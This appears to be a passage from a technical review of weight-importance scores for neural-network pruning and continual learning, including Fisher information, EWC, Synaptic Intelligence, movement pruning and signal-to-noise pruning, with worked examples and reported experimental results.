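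Even the Hessian's diagonal is not easy to compute. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by choosing a random sign for every weight, multiplying the Hessian by the vector of signs, and then multiplying each entry of the result by the corresponding weight's sign. The estimate is right on average, but a single draw also includes the cross terms. For A and its partner, one draw gives a curvature of either 7.8 or 0.2, with equal chances, so A's saliency comes out as 2.5 or 0.064 instead of the correct 1.28. Averaging many draws would solve this but take many times the computation.

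### Magnitude, with and without the inputs

Magnitude, the absolute value of the weight, can be computed without data. Hassibi and Stork point out that ranking by magnitude amounts to assuming that every weight has the same curvature and that the cross terms are zero. They found strong cross terms in every problem they examined, so the second assumption looks wrong, but magnitude is still the most common pruning score.

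Weight decay offers a partial explanation. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Efficient Neural Network Pruning* (Tessier, Gripon and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual argument that if a weight does little to reduce the error, decay outweighs the pull of the data and the weight shrinks. By the balance derived in the previous section, weights whose curvature is well below the decay strength lose most of their size, so magnitude contains information about curvature. But the effect fades once the curvature is well above the decay strength. With a decay strength of 0.1 under SGD, weights with curvatures of 10 and 100 keep 99% and 99.9% of their values, so magnitude hardly distinguishes them.

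In *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them*, Nowak, Grooten and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding the gradient to magnitude helps in choosing which weights to remove. They trained networks that keep only a fixed share of their possible connections and repeatedly replace low-scoring ones with new ones. Some of their scores add or multiply the sizes of the weight and its gradient, so a large gradient makes the weight more likely to be kept. Another divides the weight's size by the gradient's, which has the opposite effect. Over roughly 7,000 training runs, most scores gave similar accuracy, and plain magnitude usually did best when the networks were very sparse. In a test on a large photograph dataset, only the product used in *SNIP* did clearly worse. But the networks kept training after every removal and could recover from losing a useful weight, so their final accuracy is weak evidence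 about whether any one weight was important.

Wanda, a pruning method for language models, multiplies the weight's size by the typical size of the signal that reaches it:

score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs over a sample of text. Computing it requires forward passes but no gradients or correct answers. Each output of a layer is a sum of terms w × x, so removing one weight changes that output by w × x, and the average squared change is w² times the average of x². Apart from a constant and a square root, this is the Optimal Brain Damage score with the squared change in the layer's own output as the loss. The score therefore doesn't account for later layers. A weight can have a low ablation effect even if removing it changes its layer's output a lot, because later layers may not use that change.

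### Averaging the squared gradient

At a minimum of the loss, the gradients from different training examples cancel, so their average is zero. Squaring each gradient before averaging removes the signs, so they no longer cancel. Suppose half the examples give weight A a gradient of +2 and the other half give it −2. The average gradient is 0, but the average squared gradient is 4. If weight D's gradients are split evenly between +0.2 and −0.2, its average gradient is also 0, but its average squared gradient is only 0.04.

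The diagonal Fisher information is an average of this kind:

F = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w)²

For each input x, the exact Fisher information also averages over the possible answers y, weighted by the network's own probabilities. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, list three reasons to use it: near a minimum it equals the curvature of the loss, it requires only first derivatives, and it is never negative. The match with curvature relies on the network's probabilities being close to the true ones.

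The empirical Fisher is a common shortcut that uses the correct answer from the dataset instead of averaging over the network's own predictions. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the Fisher information this way. The empirical Fisher usually stays above zero at a minimum, but it vanishes if the network fits every example exactly. Hassibi and Stork's XOR network had zero error on every example, so every gradient and every average squared gradient was zero. The curvatures were not zero, because moving the weights would still have changed the outputs. The exact Fisher avoids this problem if the network's outputs are the means of a probability distribution with a fixed spread, because answers drawn from that distribution differ from the mean and produce gradients.

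The example weights have curvatures of 4 for A, 0.04 for D and 0 for the two unused weights. The table below gives their scores at their minimum. The Fisher column assumes an exact match with curvature.

| Weight | Final value | Weight × average gradient | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 4 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
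| D | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.0128 | 0.04 |

Magnitude gives A and D the same score, as displacement did. Late fluctuation separated A from D but grouped A with the unused weights B and C. Optimal Brain Damage and Fisher separate A from D and give B and C a score of zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon has to invert the Hessian, which has no inverse here because the rows for B and C are all zeros. Hassibi and Stork therefore add a constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ to the diagonal, after which B's score is at most about 10⁻⁷. Wanda also gives B and C a score of zero, since their token never appears and their input is always zero, but it can separate A from D only if their inputs differ in size.

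The curvatures in this example are made up, and we could not infer them from A's steadiness alone. If gradient noise is proportional to the Fisher score, the formulas in the previous section predict that A and D fluctuate equally under SGD, and that D's variance is about ten times A's under Adam. The example's hundredfold difference would need an additional cause, such as extra noise in D's gradients.

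### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Fisher information to stop a network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

In this formula, w* is the weight's value after the old task, F is its Fisher score on the old data, and λ, which is unrelated to weight decay, sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls the weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights with higher scores. Suppose λ = 1 and the new task's loss, which has a curvature of 1, would on its own move both A and D to 0.30. With the penalty, A settles at 0.70, while D moves almost all the way, to 0.32. The penalty has no effect on a weight like B, so the new task alone determines its value.

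In a network trained with this penalty, a weight that stays still during the new task may well be one the old task needs, because the penalty discourages movement more for weights with higher Fisher scores. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so the same inference doesn't apply.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With plain SGD, the network quickly forgot earlier tasks. With an equal penalty for changing each weight, it retained more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly. With penalties set by the Fisher score, it retained earlier tasks while learning new ones. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well. The method is still common, but *SLE-FNO* (2026) notes that storing separate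 Fisher scores for each old task adds overhead, and that very large scores can make later tasks hard to learn.

The results depend on how F is computed. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared several ways of computing F on small photographs from ten categories, which the network learned two at a time.

| Version of the Fisher score | Final accuracy | Total training time |
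|---|---|---|
| All possible answers, all training examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| All possible answers, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One answer drawn from the network's predictions | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Correct answer (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Correct answer, gradients combined in batches before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No protection | 69.5% | 627 s |

Using fewer examples did less harm than approximating the calculation over possible answers. But for a language model, the exact calculation needs a separate gradient for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so sampling answers at random is more practical.

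The batched version is popular because standard software returns only the combined gradient of a batch, but its scores can be far too small. If the gradients of individual examples are independent and average to zero over the dataset, the square of the mean gradient of a batch of 128 is typically 128 times smaller than the mean of the squares. van de Ven found that this version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger. The ranking of weights stays the same if all their scores shrink by the same factor. This holds for independent gradients at a minimum of the loss, but not elsewhere. Adam's squared-gradient accumulator also squares the combined gradient of each batch, so it can be off in the same way.

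### Small changes and removal

The Fisher score measures sensitivity, which is the right quantity for a penalty meant to keep a weight near its old value. How much removing a weight increases the loss also depends on the weight's size. In the first section's example of a small, sensitive weight and a large, less sensitive one, the Fisher score ranks the small weight first. Ablation ranks the large one first, as does ½Fw², which approximates Optimal Brain Damage.

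A low Fisher score is also weaker evidence that a weight is unimportant than a high score is that a weight is important. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained to play a single Atari game. Noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights did less harm than noise spread evenly over all the weights, which suggests that the scores are informative. They then restricted the noise to changes that, according to the Fisher scores, should not have affected the output at all. This noise did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

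A weight can have a gradient and Fisher score of zero even when a large change to it would affect the network's output. This can happen with a ReLU unit, a neuron that passes on positive sums unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If its sum is negative for every example, its incoming weights have gradients and Fisher scores of exactly zero. Small changes to those weights have no effect, but a larger change can make the sum positive for some examples and so change what the unit passes to the rest of the network.

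### Memory Aware Synapses

The correct answers may no longer be available by the time somebody wants to score a model. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, replaced the loss with the network's output f(x), which requires inputs but no labels:

score = average of |∂‖f(x)‖² / ∂w|

The quantity ‖f(x)‖² is the sum of the squared outputs. Because it is a single number, its gradient takes one backward pass per example, whereas computing a gradient for each output separately takes one pass per output. Aljundi and colleagues use the resulting scores to set how strongly each weight is held near its old value, as in elastic weight consolidation. They can also update the scores on whatever data the network receives in use, since any inputs can be used to compute them. A weight like B would score zero until its token appeared, and its score could then rise sharply.

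"Memory Aware Synapses" argues that using the network's output avoids the problem of loss gradients being near zero at a minimum. This is a good objection to scores based on the average gradient, but the exact Fisher also mostly avoids the problem, because it squares each gradient before averaging. The paper's shortcut, which measures how much a weight affects the sum of the squared outputs, can miss a weight that shifts the balance between answers. If a network gives two answers scores of 3 and 4, changing the first by −0.04 and the second by +0.03 leaves the sum of squares almost the same, so a weight that produces such changes gets a score near zero.

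### The rescaling test

Different sets of weights can make a ReLU network compute the same function. If you multiply all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the sum) by a positive number a, its output is also multiplied by a. If you then divide its outgoing weights by a, the next layer receives the same signal as before. Removing any given weight does the same damage in both versions of the network, so a score meant to track that damage should be the same in both.

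Suppose A is an incoming weight and a is 10. Its value goes from 0.80 to 8.0. The same effect on the output now takes ten times as much movement, so every gradient is ten times smaller, and the curvature and Fisher score are a hundred times smaller. Optimal Brain Damage gives ½ × 0.04 × 8.0², which is still 1.28. Gonon and colleagues prove this for rescaling in general. For an incoming weight, the scores change as follows:

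| Score | Data and computation needed | After rescaling by a |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | none | multiplied by a |
| Wanda | unlabelled inputs, forward passes | multiplied by a |
| Weight × gradient | one labelled batch, one forward and one backward pass | unchanged |
| Optimal Brain Damage | labelled data, about the cost of a gradient | unchanged |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | labelled data, work for every pair of weights | unchanged |
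| Fisher | inputs, with labels or sampled answers, a gradient per example | divided by a² |
| Fisher × squared weight | the same | unchanged |
| Memory Aware Synapses | unlabelled inputs, a gradient per example | divided by a |

Wanda is less sensitive to rescaling than its row indicates, because it compares only weights that feed the same output. Scaling up a unit multiplies all its incoming weights by the same number, so their order stays the same. Its outgoing weights shrink by that factor, but their inputs grow by the same factor, so their scores don't change. Optimal Brain Damage is more sensitive to rescaling than its row indicates if its curvatures are estimated from a single random draw, because rescaling changes the stray cross terms in that estimate by different amounts.

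Gonon and colleagues tested how rescaling affects pruning. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, and multiplied randomly chosen channels by 128 or 4,096, compensating in the next layer to keep the network's output the same. They then removed the smallest 80% of the weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trained again. Accuracy was 15.8%, compared with 66.5% without rescaling. When they removed only 10%, rescaling made almost no difference (68.8% against 69.0%). They also tried a score that multiplies the sizes of the weights along each path from input to output and adds up the paths that pass through a given weight. Rescaling cannot change this score, and using it to remove 80% of the weights gave 66.0% accuracy with or without rescaling.

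So magnitude worked well on the network as training had left it. Ordinary training doesn't multiply random channels by 4,096. The starting values and weight decay keep the scales of different units roughly comparable, and magnitude scores depend on that to work. The test shows that magnitude can fail badly, but not how often it does in practice. The same rescaling is possible beyond ReLU units, including in a language model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, because signals there pass through two weight matrices with only a weighted average between them.

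Rescaling also changes raw measures of stability. If we multiply A by 10 at every checkpoint, each checkpoint still computes the same function, but A's displacement rises from 0.78 to 7.8 and its late standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.10. A then has the same late standard deviation and Fisher score (0.04) as D, although removing A still raises the loss by 1.28. Sign persistence does not change, nor do displacement and late standard deviation when divided by final size. But a training run started from the rescaled weights wouldn't follow the rescaled path. Under SGD, A's gradients would be ten times smaller and the distance it had to cover ten times larger, so it would need a learning rate a hundred times as high to follow that path. Under Adam, it would need one ten times as high.

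## Which importance scores can be read from the training run itself?

The scores in the previous section are computed from one saved copy of a network. Training computes a gradient and an update for every weight at every step, but most training code keeps almost none of them. Some scores can be computed by adding up these numbers during the run, with no separate pass through the data afterwards.

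### Synaptic Intelligence

Suppose a weight moves by Δ in one step while the slope of the loss is g. The loss then changes by about g × Δ. Adding up these products over the whole run divides the total fall in the loss among the weights:

credit = −Σ g(t) Δ(t)

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, turned this credit into a score by dividing it by the squared displacement:

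score = credit / (displacement² + ξ)

The score is the steepness of a parabola that has its minimum at the weight's final value and falls by the credited amount over the distance the weight travelled. The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. The score replaces the Fisher score in the penalty of elastic weight consolidation.

Weight A moves 0.78 down a parabola of curvature 4. Without noise or cross terms, the loss falls by ½ × 4 × 0.78² = 1.22, and dividing by 0.78² gives a score of 2, half the curvature. D moves the same distance but is credited with a loss reduction of only 0.012, so its score is 0.02. B and C score zero because their gradients are zero. When weights interact, the score generally matches curvature in this way only on average over random starting points.

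The method stores a running sum and a starting value for each weight. It does one extra multiplication and one extra addition per weight at each step, using a gradient that training has already computed.

If two weights have the same credit, the one that moved half as far as the other gets about four times the score. But a weight that never moves has no credit, so its score is zero.

Eckhoff and Reiher (2024), in *CoRe Optimizer*, built a running version of this credit into an optimiser that can freeze the highest-scoring weights in each layer. When this option is used, those weights are stable because the optimiser freezes them, so their stability is not independent evidence that they matter.

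### Loss Change Allocation

In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculated credit more accurately by using the gradient over the whole training set instead of one batch. They also accounted for changes in the gradient within a step by averaging its values at the start, middle and end, weighted 1:4:1. If the result was still off by 0.001 or more, they divided the step further. The weights' credits then added up to within 1% of the actual change in the loss.

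This method stores only one running total per weight, but it needs a great deal of computation. Lan and colleagues' digit classifier takes 220 steps to go through its training data once, so a full gradient takes about 220 times as much computation as a batch gradient. Computing another full gradient at the midpoint of each step doubles that. They therefore used only small image classifiers.

"LCA: Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training" reports that on an average step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect helped to lower the loss. The rest raised it. Most individual weights also helped on about half the steps and hurt on the other half. In ResNet-20, a weight reversed direction about once every 6.7 steps, so its total credit is what remains after many helpful and harmful steps cancel out.

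Credit can also be a very bad guide to whether a network needs a weight. In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, changes to the last layer's weights raised the loss overall. When Lan and colleagues froze that layer at its random starting values, the network reached a lower training loss. The frozen layer had zero displacement and zero credit, but every prediction still passed through it. Lan and colleagues suggested pruning by credit but left it to future work.

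### The bias in Synaptic Intelligence

Synaptic Intelligence takes the gradient and the update from the same batch, which inflates the credit. Suppose a weight is at its minimum and batches give it gradients of +0.1 and −0.1 equally often. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, each step moves the weight by 0.001 in the direction opposite the gradient and adds 0.0001 to its credit. After 10,000 steps its credit is 1.0, nearly as much as A's for its whole climb, although the weight has only moved back and forth around its minimum.

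Zenke and colleagues knew that noise would make their credits too large and weakened the penalty to compensate. Benzing's *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) showed that most of the method's performance comes from this error. Adam divides each gradient g by √v, where v is the squared-gradient accumulator, so the credit from noise on one step is proportional to g²/√v. Since g² averages about v, this credit is on average roughly proportional to √v, the square root of a rough Fisher score.

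Benzing tested this by splitting the score into two parts. He removed the bias by multiplying each update by the gradient of a second, independent batch, so that the noise in the two would cancel on average. He then isolated the bias by multiplying the update by the difference between the two batch gradients, which is pure noise. The bias was five to six times as large as the rest of the score.

He then used each version to protect old tasks, on ten digit tasks with differently shuffled pixels and on six sets of small photographs:

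| Score used for protection | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Its bias alone | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| Synaptic Intelligence without the bias | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Square root of the accumulator | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The bias alone worked as well as the full score, and removing it made the results worse. The accuracies are too close to show much about which weights each score selects, but Benzing also compared the scores weight by weight. The correlation between Synaptic Intelligence and √v was close to 1 on the digits and about 0.9 on the first set of photographs. These correlations include the division by squared displacement, so displacement seems to have had little influence on the score.

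Memory Aware Synapses also approximates the square root of Fisher, but for a different reason. If a network is confident, one answer makes up nearly all of the sum of squared probabilities. The score is then roughly the average absolute gradient of that answer's log-probability, whereas Fisher averages the squared gradient. For bell-shaped gradients centred near zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of the average square. Benzing found that the score's correlation with the square root of Fisher was about 0.9 on the digits and close to 1 on the photographs.

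Taking a square root doesn't change the order of the weights, so all three methods rank weights the same way to the extent that these approximations hold. This probably explains why Synaptic Intelligence agreed closely with the Fisher score in the 2022 comparison in the first section.

The result depends on the optimiser. Under SGD, the bias is the sum of η × g², with no square root, and a falling learning rate gives the early gradients too much influence. An optimiser that divided by v instead of √v would give every weight the same bias, so the score would lose most of its information.

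A weight's Synaptic Intelligence score may also be linked to how much it fluctuates late in training. If gradient noise is proportional to curvature, the formula in the second section gives a variance under Adam that is proportional to 1/√v, so a weight with a high score should fluctuate little. Under SGD, the same assumption implies that all weights fluctuate equally, so the link disappears. This prediction comes from formulas, not measurements, and Feng and Tu's results with Adam are evidence against it.

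### Movement pruning

Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, wanted to remove weights from language models during fine-tuning. Magnitude is a poor guide there because fine-tuning barely changes the weights. The ones that start out smallest mostly end up smallest, so the new task has little influence on which ones go. Apart from a constant, their score is

score = −Σ g(t) w(t)

Movement pruning scores a weight by adding up, over the training steps, the previous section's signed first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed at that step. *SNIP* uses the absolute value of a single such estimate. The movement pruning score rises when the gradient pushes the weight away from zero and falls when it pushes the weight towards zero.

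Under plain SGD, before any pruning, the summed score is about half the change in the squared weight, divided by the learning rate, minus a penalty for jitter. Suppose one weight shrinks from 0.80 to 0.75 and another grows from 0.02 to 0.07. Ignoring the learning rate and jitter, the large weight scores −0.039 and the small one +0.002, so pruning removes the large one first. A weight that stays still scores about zero, so it ranks below the growing weights and above the shrinking ones.

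The method stores one extra number per weight. It leaves low-scoring weights out of the network's calculations but keeps updating their scores, so those weights can return.

Sanh and colleagues compared movement pruning with magnitude pruning on BERT, a language model with about 84 million weights outside its embeddings. On a question-answering test, the full model scored 88.1 for overlap with the correct answers. With only 3% of the weights left, magnitude pruning scored 54.5 and movement pruning scored 76.3. A variant of movement pruning that kept the weights above a fixed importance threshold, instead of a fixed share of the weights, scored 79.9. With 10% left, the gap was much smaller, at 78.5 for magnitude pruning and 81.7 for movement pruning. With more than 70% left, magnitude pruning did better.

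So growth during fine-tuning helped identify a small set of useful weights but was a poor guide to which weights could be removed first. As in Nowak and colleagues' experiments, the remaining weights kept training and could compensate for the removed ones.

### Adam's accumulator as a Fisher score

Adam already stores an average squared gradient for every weight, so using it as a Fisher score needs no extra computation. Developers only have to save it with the model, which takes one number per weight, but most who release models don't include it.

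*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) compared this accumulator on six tasks with the empirical Fisher, which uses the correct answers. Two of the tasks merge several fine-tuned models by averaging each weight across the models, giving more influence to models in which that weight has a higher Fisher score. The last column gives the time taken to compute the Fisher scores. Loading the accumulator took less than a second.

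| Task | Fisher | Accumulator | Simple alternative | Fisher time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5 language models | 53.6% | 58.0% | 48.5% (plain average) | 8.1 hours |
| Merging RoBERTa language models | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.9% (plain average) | 7 minutes |
| Removing 75% of an image classifier's weights | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.8% (random) | 2.5 seconds |
| Keeping fine-tuned values only for selected weights | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 (random) | 12 minutes |
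| Choosing a dataset for extra training | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.14 (largest first) | 14 hours |
| Elastic weight consolidation on small photographs | 76.0% | 75.3% | 61.8% (no protection) | 21 minutes |

In the dataset row, each method ranked ten candidate datasets, and its score is the average of 1/rank for the best dataset. With 21 candidates, Fisher scored higher than the accumulator (0.31 against 0.26).

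The accumulator is a usable substitute on most of these tasks. But similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two scores rank individual weights similarly, because different selections of weights can work equally well. The pruning test also multiplied each score by the squared weight and compared the result only with random removal, so weight magnitude alone might explain much of the outcome.

The averaging window can cause errors because it includes gradients from when the weights had different values. At Adam's usual setting of 0.999, the accumulator covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. When Li and colleagues recomputed the squared batch gradients from the finished model, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three tests of elastic weight consolidation. Shortening the window to about 20 steps didn't solve the problem. On the photographs, it lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 72.8%, probably because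 so few gradients give a noisy average.

An accumulator may be less reliable if it is taken early in training. When Li and colleagues merged the T5 checkpoints that performed best individually, instead of the final ones, Fisher did better than the accumulator (59.0% against 55.1%), the reverse of the result in the table.

Squaring the combined gradient of a batch, as Adam does, causes a separate error. Benzing works out its size for a batch of b examples:

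average squared batch gradient = (1 − 1/b) × (average gradient)² + (1/b) × empirical Fisher

Suppose two weights both have an empirical Fisher score of 1, but the first has an average gradient of 0 and the second has an average gradient of 0.1. The second weight's accumulator is about 3.6 times as large as the first's with batches of 256, and about 21 times as large with batches of 2,048. A large batch can therefore make a weight that is still being pushed steadily in one direction look far more important than one that has settled.

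When Benzing raised the batch size from 256 to 2,048, the accuracy of Synaptic Intelligence fell to 96.2% on the digits and 70.0% on the photographs. He corrected the accumulator by subtracting the gradient of a second batch before squaring, which cancels the average gradient and leaves the noise. Accuracy with this correction was 97.1% and 74.4%. The correction needs two gradients per step, but splitting each batch in half provides them without extra computation. Large language models often train on batches of millions of tokens, so the uncorrected accumulator could be much less accurate for them than in these tests.

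Without rescaling to offset the factor of 1/b, elastic weight consolidation reached only 61.5% on the photographs, no better than no protection.

In one version of the shuffled-digit test, the network also had to identify which task an image came from. In that version, the accumulator scored 29.6%, compared with 46.7% for no protection and 48.3% for Fisher.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

A Bayesian neural network stores a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. This range, the posterior distribution, is usually approximated by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) ranks weights for pruning by

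signal-to-noise ratio = |μ| / σ

A weight scores highly if it is large compared with the uncertainty about its value. Training draws a random value from each weight's distribution, computes the loss, and adds a penalty for moving the distribution away from a fixed starting one, called the prior. Training narrows a weight's distribution if small changes to the weight greatly increase the loss, and leaves it as wide as the prior if they have no effect. Learning a standard deviation for each weight as well as a mean doubles the number of trainable values (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification*, 2022). In the 2015 work, each training step took about twice as long as with dropout.

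A cheaper version uses the mean and variance of the weight's own path late in training, which require the same two stored numbers per weight that Maddox and colleagues used. The squared ratio is then w²/V, where V is late fluctuation. What this measures depends on the gradient noise. Putting the second section's formulas for V into the ratio gives the following, apart from constants:

| Gradient noise | Squared ratio under SGD | Squared ratio under Adam |
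|---|---|---|
| Same for every weight | h w² (Optimal Brain Damage) | h w² (Optimal Brain Damage) |
| Proportional to curvature h | w² (squared magnitude) | √h w² |
| Proportional to h² | w²/h | w² (squared magnitude) |

If every weight receives the same noise, the ratio ranks weights exactly as Optimal Brain Damage does. But in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, real networks fall between the second and third rows. Under SGD, the ratio would then be no better than magnitude and might penalise high-curvature weights. Under Adam, it would add at most a little information about curvature to what magnitude provides. All this assumes a window long enough for the weights to reach their full spread.

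The path-based version fails for unused weights. The ratio is 0.80/0.01 = 80 for A and 8 for D, but it is infinite for B, whose standard deviation is zero. Adding a small constant to the variance may not help. With a constant of 10⁻⁸, B still scores 500 and ranks first.

The prior solves this problem. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, use an optimiser called IVON, which sets the variance of each weight's posterior distribution to

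variance = 1 / (λ(h + δ))

Here λ acts like the number of training examples, and δ is the strength of weight decay, which represents the prior. With λ = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, A has a standard deviation of 0.005 and a ratio of 160, and D has a ratio of 18. B has no curvature, so its standard deviation is 0.1 and its ratio is at most 0.5. B, which the network doesn't use, now ranks below A and D, which it does use.

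IVON derives this variance from the curvature of the loss, which it estimates by computing gradients at slightly perturbed weights. A low variance therefore means that the loss is sensitive to the weight, whether or not the weight moved much during training.

### Pruning the most uncertain weights

Cong and colleagues applied IVON to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains two small matrices whose product is added to a larger one. After training, they zeroed the 10% of weights in each small matrix that had the highest variance. Since λ and δ are the same for every weight, this removes the weights with the lowest estimated curvature, whatever their size.

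IVON was compared with AdamW for fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on six sets of common-sense questions. Average accuracy was 80.8% with IVON and 79.5% with AdamW. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 13.3 percentage points with IVON and 18.7 with AdamW. IVON added 1.5 milliseconds to a training step of 167 milliseconds.

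These gains combine the effects of the optimiser and the pruning. IVON raised the average score from 87.6 to 88.1 in a separate set of language tests without pruning, so some of the accuracy gain probably comes from the optimiser.

Cong and colleagues also varied only the pruning, removing between 0% and 50% of the weights. Removing a small share improved calibration considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. At every level, removing the most uncertain weights left a better model than removing random ones.

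So keeping the low-variance weights worked better than keeping a random selection. But weight decay pulls low-curvature weights towards zero, so the highest-variance weights may also have been the smallest. A comparison with random pruning can't rule that out. Removing a LoRA weight also undoes only part of the fine-tuning and leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

Turishcheva, Ramapuram and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrap Your Own Variance*, did compare against magnitude. They trained a large image model with a Bayesian method and removed weights without retraining. At best, pruning by signal-to-noise ratio gave 12% better accuracy than magnitude pruning, with a model that was 25% sparser. This is better evidence that a weight's uncertainty adds information beyond its size, though again the uncertainty came from a trained posterior and not from the weight's path during training.

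Results on smaller networks mostly indicate that weights with a low ratio are dispensable. In *Bayesian Neural Networks at Scale* (2020), a digit classifier lost no accuracy until about 60% of its weights were removed. *Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification* (2021) reports that pruning by Fisher score alone was effective for only a small share of a network, because so many of the scores were close to zero. Combining the Fisher score with magnitude raised that share to as much as 60%.

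*A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) provides a counterexample, using variances measured from the weights' movements. The experimenters trained networks to convergence with dropout. They then continued training without dropout but with random noise added to the updates, and recorded 10,000 samples of the weights. A pruning rule that treats a weight's spread as robustness did better than the signal-to-noise ratio, which treats it as noise. This may be because dropout trains a network to tolerate disturbances, so a weight could vary widely and still be useful.

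A high ratio after one task doesn't mean a weight will stay still during the next, either. *Robust Continual Learning through a Comprehensively Progressive Bayesian Neural Network* (2022) followed a network through a sequence of digit tasks and grouped its weights by their ratio after the first task. The weights with the highest ratios changed more on the later tasks than those with the lowest. Some low-ratio weights may have received almost no gradient from any task, as B would if its token never appeared.

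## In small networks, are the weights that move least the ones worth keeping?

In *Neural Network Structure Simplification by Assessing Evolution in Node Weight Magnitude*, Riedel and Segev (2024) used weight stability to measure the importance of nodes (neurons). They scored each node by counting the epochs, or passes through the training data, in which its weights kept their magnitude within a set tolerance. A high count is supposed to indicate an influential node, which would let a developer simplify the network without the repeated retraining that many pruning methods need.

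Riedel and Segev tried this on four datasets, two of them from the life sciences, with convolutional networks and other deep networks. They found that the convolutional networks tended to add influential nodes early in training. If influential nodes are defined as stable ones, this finding only describes when nodes settle. The advantage they report is speed, and their abstract mentions no comparison with removing nodes at random or by size. Without that comparison, a network that still works after losing its least stable nodes may just have had more nodes than it needed.

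Such a count can go wrong, as the four example weights show. Suppose training lasts 100 epochs, A and D take 40 epochs to climb, and the tolerance is 0.05 around the final value. A scores about 60. D jitters, so it is inside the tolerance only 38% of the time after its climb and scores about 23. B and C, which the network doesn't use, score 100 each. Without weight decay, all the weights of a ReLU unit whose sum is negative for every example would also score 100.

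Belhaouari and Islam's *Neural Network Optimization with Weight Evolution* also scores weights by their history, but it keeps magnitude in the score. It averages each weight's values over all of training and gives later epochs more influence. If that influence grows in proportion to the epoch number and A climbs steadily, A's average is 0.76. A weight that makes the same climb in the last 40 epochs averages 0.29, and B averages 0.05. So between two weights of the same final size, the one that settled earlier scores higher, and the unused weight still scores lowest. This seems a more sensible way to use stability, though whether weights that settle early matter more than late ones of the same size is a separate question.

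### Lottery tickets

Most of the other evidence from small networks comes from pruning, and it suggests that the weights worth keeping are those that moved a lot. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network, removed the smallest weights in each layer, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. They repeated this many times, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each round. They proposed that a large network contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", whose starting values happen to suit it for learning the task.

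Their main test network had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. It learned fastest with 21.1% of its weights, reaching its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was over 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and with 3.6% left it was about as accurate. Three convolutional networks for small colour photographs were most accurate with between 4.6% and 26.4% of their weights, improving on the full networks by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

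In an appendix, Frankle and Carbin report that the weights that survived pruning had moved more than the rest when the full network was first trained, mostly away from zero. This is what they would expect if winning tickets work because their weights start in a good place to learn from, rather than because they start close to their trained values.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Frankle and Carbin point out, selecting weights by final size also selects for movement. Suppose weights start at random values from a bell curve, and training moves each one by an independent random amount of the same typical size, regardless of its usefulness. If we keep the 20% of weights that end up largest, they will have moved about 1.7 times as far as the others (comparing root-mean-square distances). So a gap between the survivors and the rest would appear even if movement were unrelated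 to usefulness.

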